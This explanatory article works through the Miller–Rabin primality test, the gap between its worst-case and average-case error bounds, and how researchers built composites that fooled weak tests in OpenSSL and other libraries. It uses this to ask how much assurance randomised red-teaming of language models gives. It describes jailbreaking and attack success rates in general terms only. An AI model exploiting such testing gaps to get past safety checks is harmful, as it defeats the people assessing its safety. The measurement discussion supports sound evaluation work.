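# Do repeated random tests reduce failures when an adversary chooses the inputs? The Miller–Rabin bound and AI red-teaming

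## Randomised tests, prime numbers and red-teaming

The Miller–Rabin primality test quickly checks whether a large whole number is prime. It uses random numbers and sometimes passes a number that is not prime, but it never rejects one that is. Each repetition with new random numbers cuts the chance of a mistake by at least three quarters, even if an adversary chose the number to fool the test. Cryptographic software has relied on this property for decades. People who check AI systems for dangerous behaviour also run many trials, often on randomly chosen inputs, and they too face adversaries, who search for inputs the trials missed. This raises the question of whether repeating those trials gives similar assurance.

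### Primes, composites and remainders

A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11. Every other whole number above 1 is composite, a product of smaller numbers, as 91 is 7 × 13. To test whether a small number is prime, it is enough to try every possible divisor up to its square root. But for a number of 250 binary digits (about 75 decimal digits), the square root is around 4 × 10^37, and no computer will finish that many divisions.

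Faster methods work with remainders. Calculating modulo n means keeping only the remainder after division by n, so 10, 17 and 24 all become 3 modulo 7. This keeps the numbers from growing much, so a computer can raise a number to an enormous power modulo n by squaring repeatedly, which takes a few hundred steps for a number of the size just mentioned.

Pierre de Fermat found in the 17th century that if n is prime and a is any whole number that n does not divide, then a^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Quanta Magazine's *How Randomness Improves Algorithms* (2023) explains how to use this fact as a test. If the remainder is not 1, n is not prime. If n = 15 and a = 2, for example, then a^(n−1) is 2^14, or 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. This proves that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5. The number a is called the base of the test,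 and a base that proves n composite is called a witness.

Some composite numbers pass Fermat's test. For example, 341 is 11 × 31, yet 2^340 leaves the remainder 1 modulo 341, just as it would if 341 were prime. Base 3 shows that 341 is composite, because 3^340 leaves the remainder 56. A worse case is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17, which passes the test for every base that shares no factor with it. Mathematicians call such numbers Carmichael numbers. When their prime factors are all very large, a randomly drawn base has almost no chance of exposing them by Fermat's test alone.

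Cryptography needs large primes because multiplying them is easy and recovering them from their product is hard. Lenstra, in *Primality Testing*, writes roughly that telling a prime from a composite is "easy" and splitting a composite into its factors is "difficult". RSA, a widely used system for encrypting and signing messages, relies on this difference. The owner of a key picks two large secret primes and publishes their product, and anyone who could factor the product could read the owner's messages or forge the owner's signature. Digital signatures, which matter as much as secrecy, let a recipient confirm who signed a piece of data and that nobody has altered it since. For this reason, NIST, the US standards agency, maintains the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*.

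So software has to produce new primes on demand. In *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, Rabin (1980) described a way to do this, which is to start from a random large number and test each odd number above it until one passes. The search is short because roughly one in 173 numbers of 250 binary digits is prime. But sometimes a program has to test a number sent by somebody else, who may be dishonest.

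Some of this cryptography is being replaced. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that both companies were quickly moving their own systems to newer standards built on different mathematics. This doesn't affect the primality test's error bound, which is a theorem about whole numbers and doesn't depend on how people use the primes.

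### Random bases and fresh rounds

According to Quanta Magazine, the first program on the first general-purpose electronic computer used randomness to simulate nuclear processes. In such simulations, random numbers represent uncertainty about the world. It is stranger to use them to test whether a given number n is prime, because the answer doesn't depend on chance.

In a randomised primality test, only the base is chosen at random. In each round, the program draws a base and uses it to run the calculation on n, the number being tested. If the base is a witness, n is certainly composite and the test stops. Otherwise, n passes the round and the program draws another base. A number that passes every round counts as prime.

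Each repetition needs a new base, drawn independently of the earlier ones, to give a new chance of hitting a witness. Testing 341 with base 2 a thousand times gives the remainder 1 every time, so nothing is learned after the first try. Rabin proved that, for this test, at most a quarter of the possible bases fail to expose a composite number. The probability that every draw fails is therefore at most 1/16 for two independent draws, 1/64 for three, and 4^−40 for forty, which is less than one in 10^24. Rabin thought thirty rounds were plenty, since the chance of error is then below one in a billion billion, much lower than the error rate of computers at the time.

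The probability here comes from the random choice of bases, which the tester controls. Rabin made no assumption about where n came from, so an adversary, someone who chooses inputs to make a test give the wrong answer, cannot raise the chance of error above one quarter per base by choosing n carefully.

### How Miller and Rabin arrived at the test

Schoof's *Four Primality Testing Algorithms* credits M. Artjuhov with first proposing the idea behind the Miller–Rabin test in 1966/67. The version that computer scientists later adopted began with Gary Miller's doctoral dissertation at Berkeley.

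Miller (1976), in *Riemann's Hypothesis and Tests for Primality*, started from Fermat's test and named two obstacles to using it. One was the existence of Carmichael numbers. The other was that the smallest witness might be so large that trying 2, 3, 4 and so on in turn would take far too long.

To detect Carmichael numbers, Miller looked at the intermediate powers computed on the way to a^(n−1). Modulo an odd prime n, only the remainders 1 and n − 1 have a square that leaves 1, but modulo a composite number, others can have this property. For example, 67 has it modulo 561, since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. In the test with base 2, 67 appears as the remainder of 2^140, two squarings before 2^560. Base 2 is therefore a witness for 561, even though 561 passes Fermat's test with the same base.

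The second obstacle was harder, and Miller got past it by assuming the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, a far-reaching conjecture about how the primes are distributed. If the hypothesis is true, every composite number has a fairly small witness, so trying all the small bases determines whether a number is prime, without randomness or error. The test was fast and deterministic, but its correctness depended on a hypothesis that nobody had proved.

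Michael Rabin learned of Miller's test in 1975, when he came to MIT as a visiting professor. He told Shasha in *An Interview with Michael Rabin* that he then brought in probability and allowed for the possibility of error. When the bases are chosen at random, it is enough that there are many witnesses, wherever they are, and Rabin could prove that there are many without relying on an unproven hypothesis. Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen had developed a different randomised test slightly earlier, but Rabin said the Miller-based test was about eight times as fast.

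After Rabin presented the test at Carnegie Mellon University in early 1976, listeners called it a beautiful but very specialised trick that would never be much use for anything except primes. Only Joe Traub, who had invited Rabin, disagreed and called it revolutionary.

The test also worked in practice. Vaughan Pratt programmed it, and Rabin reports that the program tested the numbers 2^p − 1, for primes p below 500, in about ten minutes, and that all its answers matched the known ones. It then identified 2^400 − 593 as the largest prime below 2^400. Donald Knuth and others soon noticed that one of the more laborious steps was unnecessary, and without that step the procedure is essentially the one used today.

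On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and of its generalisation to a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a full recheck of the computer-readable proof, which finished without errors. Miller's deterministic test requires only that generalisation, so it no longer depends on an unproved conjecture. The test is still slow because, according to *Finding primes & proving primality*, it has to try every base up to 2(log n)², where log is the natural logarithm. For a number of 1,024 binary digits, the size of the primes in a common kind of RSA key, that is about a million bases. Forty random bases already make the error too small for a user to notice, so programmers have little reason to switch.

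### Language models, safety checks and red-teaming

A language model is a program that takes a text prompt from a user and generates an answer piece by piece. At each step the model computes probabilities for the next piece, and the software usually draws one at random. The same prompt can therefore lead to a harmless answer on one occasion and a harmful one on the next.

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building weapons. Many also add a safety check, a procedure that decides whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. The check may be a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories such as allowed and forbidden, or another language model used as a judge. Both the training and the checks sometimes fail.

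Developers use red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make an AI system misbehave, to find failures before somebody else does. Some red-teamers are people who write prompts by hand, and some are programs that generate thousands of prompts. Much of the work is jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse.

According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), red-teaming traditionally gave testers qualitative information about a system's weaknesses and the kinds of attack that find them. Increasingly, testers use it to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that a judge counts as met, under a stated number of attempts per goal. Developers and researchers then cite these rates as evidence that one system is safer than another, or that a repair worked.

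The decision to release a model depends on the faults that remain after testing, and a list of the faults already fixed does not show how many are left. Developers would therefore like to know the residual failure rate, the share of bad inputs that still get through after testing. Even a small rate can matter. If a service receives ten million harmful requests in a year and stops all but one in ten thousand, a thousand still succeed, and for the most serious kinds of harm a single success may be too many.

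The attack success rate is an imperfect guide to that quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this estimate depends on which goals the testers sampled, what the attackers could do, and who or what judged the results, and that the judge is often a poor substitute for the developer's intended standard. A standard can also be precise but worthless, as in their example of a rule that counts any answer containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable. Judging is easier in primality testing, because "composite" has one meaning and a witness proves that a number is composite.

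### The question

Suppose a developer runs forty safety tests with random inputs or random draws, and the AI system passes them all. Forty random rounds of Miller–Rabin make the chance of a primality error negligible, even if an adversary chose the number. Do forty random safety tests give the same assurance about an AI system when an adversary chooses its inputs?

Red-teaming can be compared to the Miller–Rabin test in two ways. In the first, the model corresponds to the number being tested and the test prompts to the bases, so a prompt that exposes a fault corresponds to a witness. In the second, a single prompt corresponds to the number, and repeated runs of a safety check on that prompt correspond to the rounds.

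On either reading, much depends on whether AI testing has a counterpart to Rabin's bound of 1/4. Rabin proved that one random draw fails to expose a composite number at most a quarter of the time, even if an adversary chooses the number. Without a bound of this kind, forty passes in a row are still evidence, but nobody can turn them into an error bound of 4^−40.

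## What the one-quarter bound guarantees

The one-quarter in Rabin's bound comes from a calculation that a reader can follow by hand on small numbers. Working through it shows which parts of the guarantee are mathematical, and so hold whatever an adversary does, and which depend on how the tester runs the test.

### One round, step by step

Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone (1996), in *Public-Key Parameters*, set out the version of the Miller–Rabin test that most software follows. The number n must be odd, so n − 1 is even. The program halves n − 1 until the result is odd. If it halves s times and ends at d, then n − 1 = 2^s × d. For n = 41, this gives 40 = 2^3 × 5, so s = 3 and d = 5.

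The program then draws a base a at random between 2 and n − 2 and computes a^d modulo n. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, n passes the round. Otherwise the program repeatedly squares the remainder modulo n, up to s − 1 times. If the remainder becomes n − 1, n passes. If the remainder becomes 1, or is still not n − 1 after s − 1 squarings, then n is composite and a is a witness. When a composite n passes the round, mathematicians call the base a liar.

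The prime 41 can pass in either way, depending on the base. With base 10, the program computes 10^5 = 100,000 = 2,439 × 41 + 1, gets a remainder of 1 and stops. With base 3, it computes 3^5 = 243, which leaves a remainder of 38. Squaring 38 leaves 9, and squaring 9 leaves 40, which is n − 1, so 41 passes on the last squaring allowed.

*RSA primality testing*, a set of course notes, explains why a prime passes with every base. In the chain of remainders a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d) and so on, up to a^(n−1), each is the square of the one before. If n is prime, the last remainder is 1, by Fermat's theorem. If x is the remainder just before a 1, then n divides x² − 1, which is (x − 1)(x + 1). A prime that divides a product divides one of the factors, so x must be 1 or n − 1. Working back from the end, we therefore find only 1s until we either meet n − 1 or reach a^d, which is then also 1. These are exactly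 the two cases in which the program lets n pass.

A composite number can divide a product without dividing either factor. For example, 91 divides 26 × 28 because 13 divides 26 and 7 divides 28. Since 26 × 28 is one less than the square of 27, that square leaves remainder 1 when divided by 91. The remainder 27 occurs when a program tests 91 with base 3. Here n − 1 is 2 × 45, and 3^45 leaves 27. Fermat's test checks only the square of 3^45, which leaves 1, so 91 passes. The Miller–Rabin test also checks 3^45 itself and rejects 91 because the remainder is 27.

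### The Monier–Rabin theorem

The number of liars depends on Euler's function φ(n), which counts the whole numbers from 1 to n that share no factor with n except 1. For n = 15 these are 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13 and 14, so φ(15) = 8. When n is a product of different primes, you can find φ(n) by subtracting 1 from each prime and multiplying the results, which for 15 gives 2 × 4. A base that shares a factor greater than 1 with n is always a witness, because every power of it also has that factor and so never leaves a remainder of 1 or n − 1 when divided by n. Only the other φ(n) bases could be liars.

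By the Monier–Rabin theorem, at most φ(n)/4 bases are liars if n is odd, composite and not equal to 9. In *Evaluation and comparison of two efficient probabilistic primality testing algorithms*, Monier (1980) proved a bound independently of Rabin. Rabin's own bound, a quarter of the numbers from 1 to n − 1, also holds for 9. Voight (2002) lists the bases for 9, of which 1 and 8 are liars and 2 to 7 are witnesses, so exactly a quarter are liars. The sharper φ(n)/4 bound fails for 9 because φ(9) is 6, and 2 is more than a quarter of 6.

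*Four Primality Testing Algorithms* proves the theorem in about a page, using an argument mainly about plus and minus signs. The remainder n − 1 can be written as −1, since the two are equal modulo n. If n is a product of different primes, then by the Chinese remainder theorem, knowing a number's remainder modulo n is equivalent to knowing its remainder modulo each of those primes. So a power of a is 1 modulo n only if it is 1 modulo every prime factor, and −1 modulo n only if it is −1 modulo every prime factor.

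The proof then picks the last power in the chain at which −1 is possible modulo every prime factor. Every liar gives 1 or −1 modulo n at that power. Modulo each prime factor, as many bases give 1 there as give −1. With three prime factors, the eight combinations of signs are therefore equally common. A liar must have the same sign modulo all three, which is true of only two combinations, so at most a quarter of the φ(n) bases are liars. Each further prime factor halves this bound. Bases that give neither 1 nor −1 modulo at least one of the primes are also witnesses, so they can only lower the share of liars.

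When n has two prime factors, p and q, the signs agree in two of the four combinations. This limits the share of liars to a half, so the proof has to find another factor of two. The share could exceed a quarter only if every base gave 1 or −1 modulo both primes at the chosen power. A short argument shows that p − 1 and q − 1 would then have to be equal, which is impossible because p and q differ. So modulo at least one of the primes, no more than half the bases give 1 or −1, and the share drops to a quarter or less. If n is divisible by the square of a prime and is not 9, at most a fifth of its φ(n) bases are liars.

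### Counting the liars of 561 and 91

The number 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, so φ(561) = 2 × 10 × 16 = 320 bases are coprime to it. It passes Fermat's test for all 320 because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. For each of these bases a, a² leaves remainder 1 modulo 3, a^10 leaves 1 modulo 11, and a^16 leaves 1 modulo 17. So a^560 leaves 1 modulo all three primes, and therefore modulo 561. *RSA primality testing* credits this divisibility criterion for Carmichael numbers to Korselt, who found it in 1899, eleven years before Carmichael produced the first examples.

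The Miller–Rabin test on 561 uses the factorization 560 = 2^4 × 35. Modulo 3, only the first power in the chain, a^35, can be −1, because all the later ones are squares. A base a is therefore a liar for 561 exactly when a^35 is 1 or −1 modulo 561. By the formula in the notes, the number of such bases is the product of the greatest common divisors of 35 with 2, 10 and 16, doubled to allow for both signs. The divisors are 1, 5 and 1, so there are 10 liars: 1, 50, 101, 103, 256, 305, 458, 460, 511 and 560. The other 310 bases that pass 561 in Fermat's test are witnesses in Miller–Rabin.

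The bound is much tighter for 91, which is 7 × 13. φ(91) = 6 × 12 = 72, and the program checks only a^45. Modulo 7, this is always 1 or −1. Modulo 13, it is 1 or −1 for half of the 72 bases, and these 36 are also the bases for which 91 passes Fermat's test. The two signs agree for half of the 36, so 91 has 18 liars, exactly a quarter of 72. Two of them are 1 and 90; 1 and n − 1 are liars for every odd composite n, and the program never draws them. A random base between 2 and 89 is one of the other 16 with a probability of 16/88, or about 18%.

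For some larger numbers, liars make up almost a quarter of all bases. Rabin reports a computer search for Carmichael numbers with three prime factors of a particular form. It found 652,969,351, for which the share of witnesses is 0.7513, and 2,000,436,751, for which it is 0.7507. In both cases all eight combinations of signs are equally common, and no base gives any other remainder. Rabin concluded that the theorem's bound of three quarters cannot be raised. By contrast, 105, or 3 × 5 × 7, has just two liars, 1 and 104, according to Menezes and colleagues.

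| Number | Prime factors | Bases sharing no factor with it | Of these, pass Fermat's test | Of these, pass Miller–Rabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 7, 13 | 72 | 36 | 18 |
| 105 | 3, 5, 7 | 48 | 16 | 2 |
| 561 | 3, 11, 17 | 320 | 320 | 10 |
| 652,969,351 | 271, 811, 2,971 | 649,539,000 | 649,539,000 | 162,384,750 |

Like 105, most composite numbers pass the test for a much smaller share of bases than 91 does. A tester who draws numbers at random can therefore get much smaller error estimates. These estimates don't hold when an adversary chooses the numbers, because the adversary can pick ones like 91.

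### Why repetition does little for Fermat's test

Fermat's test gives the right answer for almost every number. According to Menezes and colleagues, there are only 105,212 Carmichael numbers up to 10^15, or about one in every 9.5 billion. But the test is only correct on most inputs, which they point out is quite different from being correct most of the time on every input.

The difference is hard to notice with a small Carmichael number such as 561. Of the numbers from 1 to 560, 240 share a factor with 561, and those are witnesses even in Fermat's test. A random base therefore exposes 561 about 43% of the time, and ten rounds miss it only about 0.4% of the time, so repetition seems to work.

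Repeating Fermat's test with random bases stops working when a Carmichael number's prime factors are all large. *RSA primality testing* gives the example of 651,693,055,693,681, a Carmichael number whose prime factors are 72,931, 87,517 and 102,103. More than 99.996% of bases share no factor with it, and it passes the test with all of them. It has a 99.86% chance of passing forty rounds with fresh random bases. A tester would need about 20,000 rounds to have an even chance of exposing it, and the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the smallest prime factor. If the prime factors had a hundred digits, any feasible number of rounds would be very unlikely to expose the number.

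Forty rounds of the Miller–Rabin test will almost certainly show that the same number is composite. By the counting formula, one in eight of the bases that share no factor with it is a liar, so the chance that the number passes all forty rounds is less than one in 10^36.

A tester who tried Fermat's test on a billion randomly chosen numbers would probably never encounter a Carmichael number, and would reasonably think the test was excellent. People find the weakness only by proving a result about all numbers or by deliberately looking for exceptions.

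### From one round to forty

The 4^−t bound depends on choosing the bases independently. For a composite n, each new base has a probability of at most 1/4 of being a liar, whatever the earlier bases were, so the probability that all t bases are liars is at most 4^−t.

Cryptographers often aim for an error probability below 2^−80. Forty rounds bring the bound to 4^−40 = 2^−80, so *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) gives forty as the number of rounds needed when n may come from an adversary. That number doesn't depend on the length of n, because the theorem's one-quarter bound is the same for a ten-digit number as for a thousand-digit one.

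The error bound describes the procedure. Rabin warned that it is not the probability that a number which passed is composite, since the number either is prime or isn't. If a tester runs fifty rounds on each of 2^100 numbers, the expected number of composites that pass is at most one. Rabin added that this holds even if the numbers are not all different. A composite that passes one fifty-round run by bad luck will almost certainly fail the next, so there is no number on which the test does badly every time.

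The probability that an accepted number is prime depends on how the number was chosen. *RSA primality testing* gives a bound for numbers picked at random from a range around n. If such a number passes t rounds, the chance that it is composite is less than roughly ln(n)/4^t, where ln is the natural logarithm. The factor ln(n) appears because only about one in ln(n) numbers of that size is prime, so the tester examines many composites for each prime. For numbers of 1,024 binary digits, ln(n) is about 710, and five extra rounds more than offset this factor.

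That calculation does not apply when an adversary chooses the inputs. If the adversary sends only composites, every number the tester accepts is composite, however many rounds it runs. The bound limits how often the tester accepts a composite. At forty rounds, the adversary would need more than 10^24 attempts on average to get one accepted.

### The adversary moves first

The bound holds against an adversary because the tester draws the bases at random after the adversary has picked n. The adversary may know the program, the theorem and the complete list of liars for n, but this doesn't help without knowing which bases the tester will draw.

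The theorem gives no guarantee when the bases are fixed before the number is chosen. Although most bases are witnesses for any given composite, a few fixed bases can all be liars for some composite, and an adversary who knows those bases can search for such a number. Menezes and colleagues list 3,215,031,751 as the smallest composite that passes with bases 2, 3, 5 and 7. A program that always used those four bases would accept it every time, while a program that drew four bases at random would accept it with probability at most 1/256.

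For every composite, most bases are witnesses, but if the composites can be of any size, no fixed, finite set of bases contains a witness for all of them. Alford, Granville and Pomerance proved that the smallest witness can be larger than any fixed limit. Choosing bases at random makes up for this, because the tester doesn't need to know which bases are witnesses, provided that the adversary doesn't know which bases the tester will choose.

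### Five premises

The argument for the 4^−t bound rests on five premises. Number theory guarantees that witnesses are abundant and that primes always pass. The tester has to make the draws independent, keep them secret, and supply the rule for combining the rounds. The premises below use "bad object" in place of "composite number" so that they can apply to other kinds of testing.

1. Every bad object has a guaranteed share of witnesses. For Miller–Rabin the share is at least three quarters. A smaller share would also do: the Solovay–Strassen test guarantees only a half, so it needs eighty rounds to reach 2^−80 instead of forty. But the guarantee has to cover every bad object. A high average is not enough, since Fermat's test has one and still fails on large Carmichael numbers.

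2. The draws are independent. Otherwise the tester can't multiply the probabilities. Suppose a program drew one random base and used its powers as the bases for the remaining rounds. If the first base for 91 were 9, the next two would be 81 and 1, which are both liars, and then the sequence would repeat. Every power of a liar for 91 is a liar, so forty such rounds would be worth no more than one. Menezes and colleagues note that for composites in general, the product of two liars is very likely to be a liar too. It isn't certain: 7 and 32 are liars for 325, but their product, 224, is a witness.

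3. The adversary cannot predict the draws. Independence does not ensure this. A tester could draw forty bases with perfectly fair dice, publish the list and use it for a year. The draws would be independent of one another, but an adversary who read the list could choose n to suit it.

4. A witness is proof, so the test never rejects a good object. This lets the tester add rounds without rejecting any primes. If each round instead had a 1% chance of rejecting a prime by mistake, forty independent rounds would reject a third of all primes. The tester would then have to start forgiving some failed rounds, and the error would no longer be 4^−t.

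5. One failed round rejects the object, and the tester decides how many rounds to run. Suppose a program accepted any number that passed at least one round in forty. A composite with liars for a quarter of its bases would then get through 99.999% of the time, because the program would reject it only if all forty bases were witnesses. The person who sent the number must not control the stopping point either. A sender who could end the test after a single pass would face an error bound of one quarter, even if the tester had planned forty rounds.

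## Numbers drawn at random and numbers chosen by an adversary

As Rabin warned, the 4^−t bound is not the probability that an accepted number is composite. That probability depends on how the number was chosen, and it can be far larger or far smaller than the bound.

### Bayes' rule and the numbers that pass

Suppose a program draws n at random from the odd numbers of a given length. Write P(pass | composite) for the chance that a composite drawn in this way passes all t rounds, and P(composite | pass) for the chance that a number which passed is composite. Since primes always pass, Bayes' rule gives

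P(composite | pass) = P(pass | composite) × P(composite) / [P(pass | composite) × P(composite) + P(prime)]

About one in 355 random odd numbers of 1,024 binary digits is prime. So if the program tests 355,000 of them, about 1,000 will be prime and 354,000 composite. A very pessimistic assumption is that a quarter of the bases are liars for every one of those composites. Under that assumption, about 88,500 composites remain alongside the 1,000 primes after one round, so 99% of the numbers that passed are composite. After three rounds, about 5,500 composites remain. Each composite had only a 1/64 chance of getting that far, yet 85% of the remaining numbers are composite because there were so many composites to begin with. The expected number of remaining composites first falls below one after ten rounds.

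When an adversary supplies only composites, P(prime) is 0 and the rule gives a probability of 1 that the number is composite, which doesn't help the tester. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, call this a "tautology" because it says only that a composite number is composite. They recommend assuming that the sender has supplied a composite and calculating the probability that the deception succeeds. That probability is at most 4^−t, a bound that requires no guess about the sender.

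The fraction of composites among the numbers that pass depends on how many senders are dishonest. If one sender in ten were dishonest and the rest sent real primes, about one in 580 of the numbers that passed three rounds would be composite. A tester might find that rate tolerable, but has no way of measuring the share of dishonest senders, which could change at any time.

Cryptographers use two measures of error. *From Worst to Average Case to Incremental Search Bounds* (2024) defines the worst-case error as the largest probability with which any composite passes, and the average-case error as the probability of a mistake on a random number. A tester facing an adversary needs a small worst-case error, but for many other uses the average-case error matters more, and it is usually much smaller.

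### The estimate for random numbers

For most composites, far fewer than a quarter of the bases are liars. For example, 105 has only two. A composite n has many liars only if n − 1 shares large factors with p − 1 for its prime factors p. This seldom happens when n is random, and it becomes rarer as n gets longer.

Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993), in *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*, turned this into a bound. They considered a program that draws odd numbers of b binary digits, independently and with equal probability, gives each number t rounds with random bases, and outputs the first number that passes them all. In the form that Albrecht and colleagues give, the probability that the output is composite is less than

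b^(3/2) × 2^t × t^(−1/2) × 4^(2 − √(tb))

provided that b is at least 21 and t is between 3 and b/9. This is already a bound on P(composite | pass), so nobody has to apply Bayes' rule to it afterwards.

For b = 1,024 and t = 3, the factors are:

- b^(3/2) = 32,768, or 2^15
- 2^t = 8, or 2^3
- t^(−1/2) ≈ 0.58, or about 2^−0.8
- √(tb) = √3,072 ≈ 55.4, so the last factor is about 4^−53.4, or 2^−106.9

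Their product is about 2^−89.6, so three rounds are enough to make a wrong answer practically impossible when the program draws the number itself. The worst-case bound for three rounds is 4^−3, or 1/64.

These figures are consistent. Working backwards with Bayes' rule gives an average probability of less than about 2^−98 that a random 1,024-bit composite passes three rounds. If some composites pass with a probability of 1/64, they can make up at most about one in 2^92 of all composites of that length, or the average would be higher. A program that had drawn a billion numbers at random every second since the Big Bang would probably not have found one, but an adversary can choose one deliberately.

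The 1993 paper also gives a simpler bound of 4^−t on P(composite | pass), for random numbers of at least 51 binary digits and any number of rounds t. *Further investigations with the strong probable prime test* extends this to all lengths from two binary digits up. This result is stronger than Rabin's bound, which limits P(pass | composite). With 354 composites for every prime, Rabin's bound would allow P(composite | pass) to be hundreds of times larger than 4^−t. The stronger result holds because most random composites have very few liars.

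Other primality tests also have different error bounds for random numbers and for numbers an adversary chooses. In *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test*, Einsele and Paterson (2023) proved average-case bounds for a test that previously had only worst-case ones. They also classified the numbers that contribute most to their estimate.

### Fewer rounds for longer numbers

The most important factor in the 1993 formula is 4^−√(tb), which depends only on the product of the number of rounds, t, and the length of the numbers, b. If the numbers are twice as long, half as many rounds give about the same assurance, which partly offsets the roughly eightfold increase in the time each round takes.

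The developers of OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source cryptographic library, built this into its primality test. A program calling the test could let the library set the number of rounds according to the length of n. The table uses the settings that Albrecht and colleagues found in a 2018 version. The middle figures in the third column come from the formula above, and the last column is 4^−t.

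| Length of n in binary digits | Rounds by default | Error bound if n is random | Error bound if an adversary chose n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12 | 2^−84 | 1 in 17 million |
| 512 | 6 | 2^−88 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 1,024 | 3 | 2^−89 | 1 in 64 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 2^−80 (OpenSSL's stated target) | 1 in 16 |

These settings are sound for generating keys. The program draws the candidates itself, so their distribution is known and the average-case estimate applies. More rounds would take longer without protecting anyone.

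The same settings are wrong for checking a number that somebody else sent, especially for the longest numbers. The average-case estimate doesn't apply because nobody drew the number at random, and the worst-case bound depends only on how many rounds the program runs. With these defaults, a user who went from 512 to 2,048 digits for extra security would have raised an adversary's chance of success from 1 in 4,096 to 1 in 16.

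### Testing the libraries with chosen numbers

Software sometimes has to check whether a number supplied by someone else is prime. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, for example, two parties agree on a secret key over a line that others can listen to. One side often supplies the public numbers this requires, including large primes. If a number that should be prime is a product of smaller numbers, an adversary may be able to split the problem of finding the key into several easier problems.

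Albrecht and colleagues describe two such situations. The messaging service Telegram's server sends its users the Diffie–Hellman numbers, so a dishonest server could work out their keys if it got a composite past their checks. In TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, the server already knows the key and gains nothing by cheating, but a dishonest developer could plant bad numbers in its software and later decrypt intercepted traffic. If the composite passed reputable tests, the developer could also claim it was an honest mistake.

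Something like this may already have happened. The developers of socat, a data-transfer tool popular with security professionals, replaced a 1,024-bit number in their program because it "was not prime". They had no record of how it was chosen and could not rule out a deliberate trapdoor.

The researchers examined fourteen libraries, including OpenSSL, GNU GMP, Botan, Bouncy Castle and the standard libraries of Java and Go, and found that most of them did badly. For each library, they worked out how it tested for primes, looked for a composite suited to that test, and calculated or measured how often the composite would pass.

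In OpenSSL's default configuration, some 2,048-bit composites passed the test with probability 1/16, although the advertised error was 2^−80. The theorem predicts 1/16 for two rounds on the worst kind of number. The arithmetic was correct, and OpenSSL drew its bases at random from a strong generator.

OpenSSL did attach a condition to its advertised figure. Debian's *BN_is_prime*, a copy of an older OpenSSL manual, gives a false positive rate of at most 2^−80 "for random input". The condition is easy to miss, and Albrecht and colleagues found no warning in the documentation about numbers from an adversary.

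Other libraries also ran too few rounds. The C# version of Bouncy Castle ran a single round when it checked Diffie–Hellman numbers received over TLS, so a well-chosen composite had a one-in-four chance of passing. Before 2007, Libgcrypt ran five rounds by default, which lowers the chance to 1 in 1,024. Its main checking function later ran 64 rounds. Several other libraries accepted certain composites every time, however many rounds the user asked for, because their bases were fixed or predictable. Java was one of the few that resisted attack. For numbers of the size used in cryptography, it combines Miller–Rabin with a Lucas test, which relies on different arithmetic, and the researchers could not find a composite with a high chance of passing both.

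A weak primality test did not always make key exchange weak. For Diffie–Hellman, OpenSSL requires both p and (p − 1)/2 to be prime, and it tests both. The researchers could not produce a deceptive pair, so OpenSSL's key exchange was unaffected. Bouncy Castle and Botan allowed a wider choice of numbers, and the researchers produced sets for them that passed the checks but gave no security.

### What the developers changed

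Before publishing, Albrecht and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of nine of the projects. They mainly recommended the Baillie–PSW test, which combines one Miller–Rabin round in base 2 with a Lucas test. No known composite passes it, and an exhaustive search up to 2^64 found none. But nobody has proved that none exists, and Pomerance has given a heuristic argument that there are infinitely many. Baillie–PSW therefore has no proven worst-case error bound, unlike forty rounds of Miller–Rabin with random bases.

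The responses varied:

- Botan's developers increased the number of rounds for checking Diffie–Hellman numbers and added the Lucas test.
- WolfSSL's developers switched to pseudorandom bases, increased the number of rounds, and stopped overriding the number that users asked for.
- Bouncy Castle's developers removed the function that checked Diffie–Hellman numbers and replaced it with a list of approved ones.
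- The developers of LibTomMath and LibTomCrypt planned to replace their fixed-base test with Baillie–PSW.
- GNU GMP, Mini-GMP and Cryptlib stayed as they were, though Cryptlib's authors pointed to a comment in the code about the test's limits.
- JSBN's developer did not reply.

Albrecht and colleagues later added details of vulnerabilities in Apple's cryptographic libraries. Apple responded by switching to pseudorandom bases, starting with iOS 12.1 and macOS Mojave 10.14.1, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2018-4398* (2019), an entry in a database of security flaws.

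OpenSSL took longer to change. Its developers were already revising the primality code to meet a US government standard when the researchers contacted them, but the revision did not deal with adversaries, and the defaults stayed weak. The developers did change the documentation. In the version 1.1.1 manual page for *BN_generate_prime*, they warn that a number whose source is "not random or not trusted" needs many more rounds. The number of rounds should be half the desired security level in bits, so an error probability of 2^−128 takes 64 rounds.

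That still left the decision to programmers, who had to read the manual and know whether their numbers were random or chosen by an adversary. Massimo and Paterson (2020), in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, argued that this was likely to cause mistakes. Their test takes only a number and answers "composite" or "probably prime". For every input, the answer is correct with probability at least 1 − 2^−128.

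On random odd 1,024-bit numbers, like those tested in key generation, their test was 17% faster than OpenSSL's default. Allowing more rounds adds little work on average, because only a number that keeps passing goes through them. Of 355 random odd numbers of this size, about 354 are composite, and nearly all of those fail in the first round. If no numbers are first ruled out by dividing by small primes, raising the maximum from 3 rounds to 64 raises the average only from about 1.01 rounds per number to 1.18.

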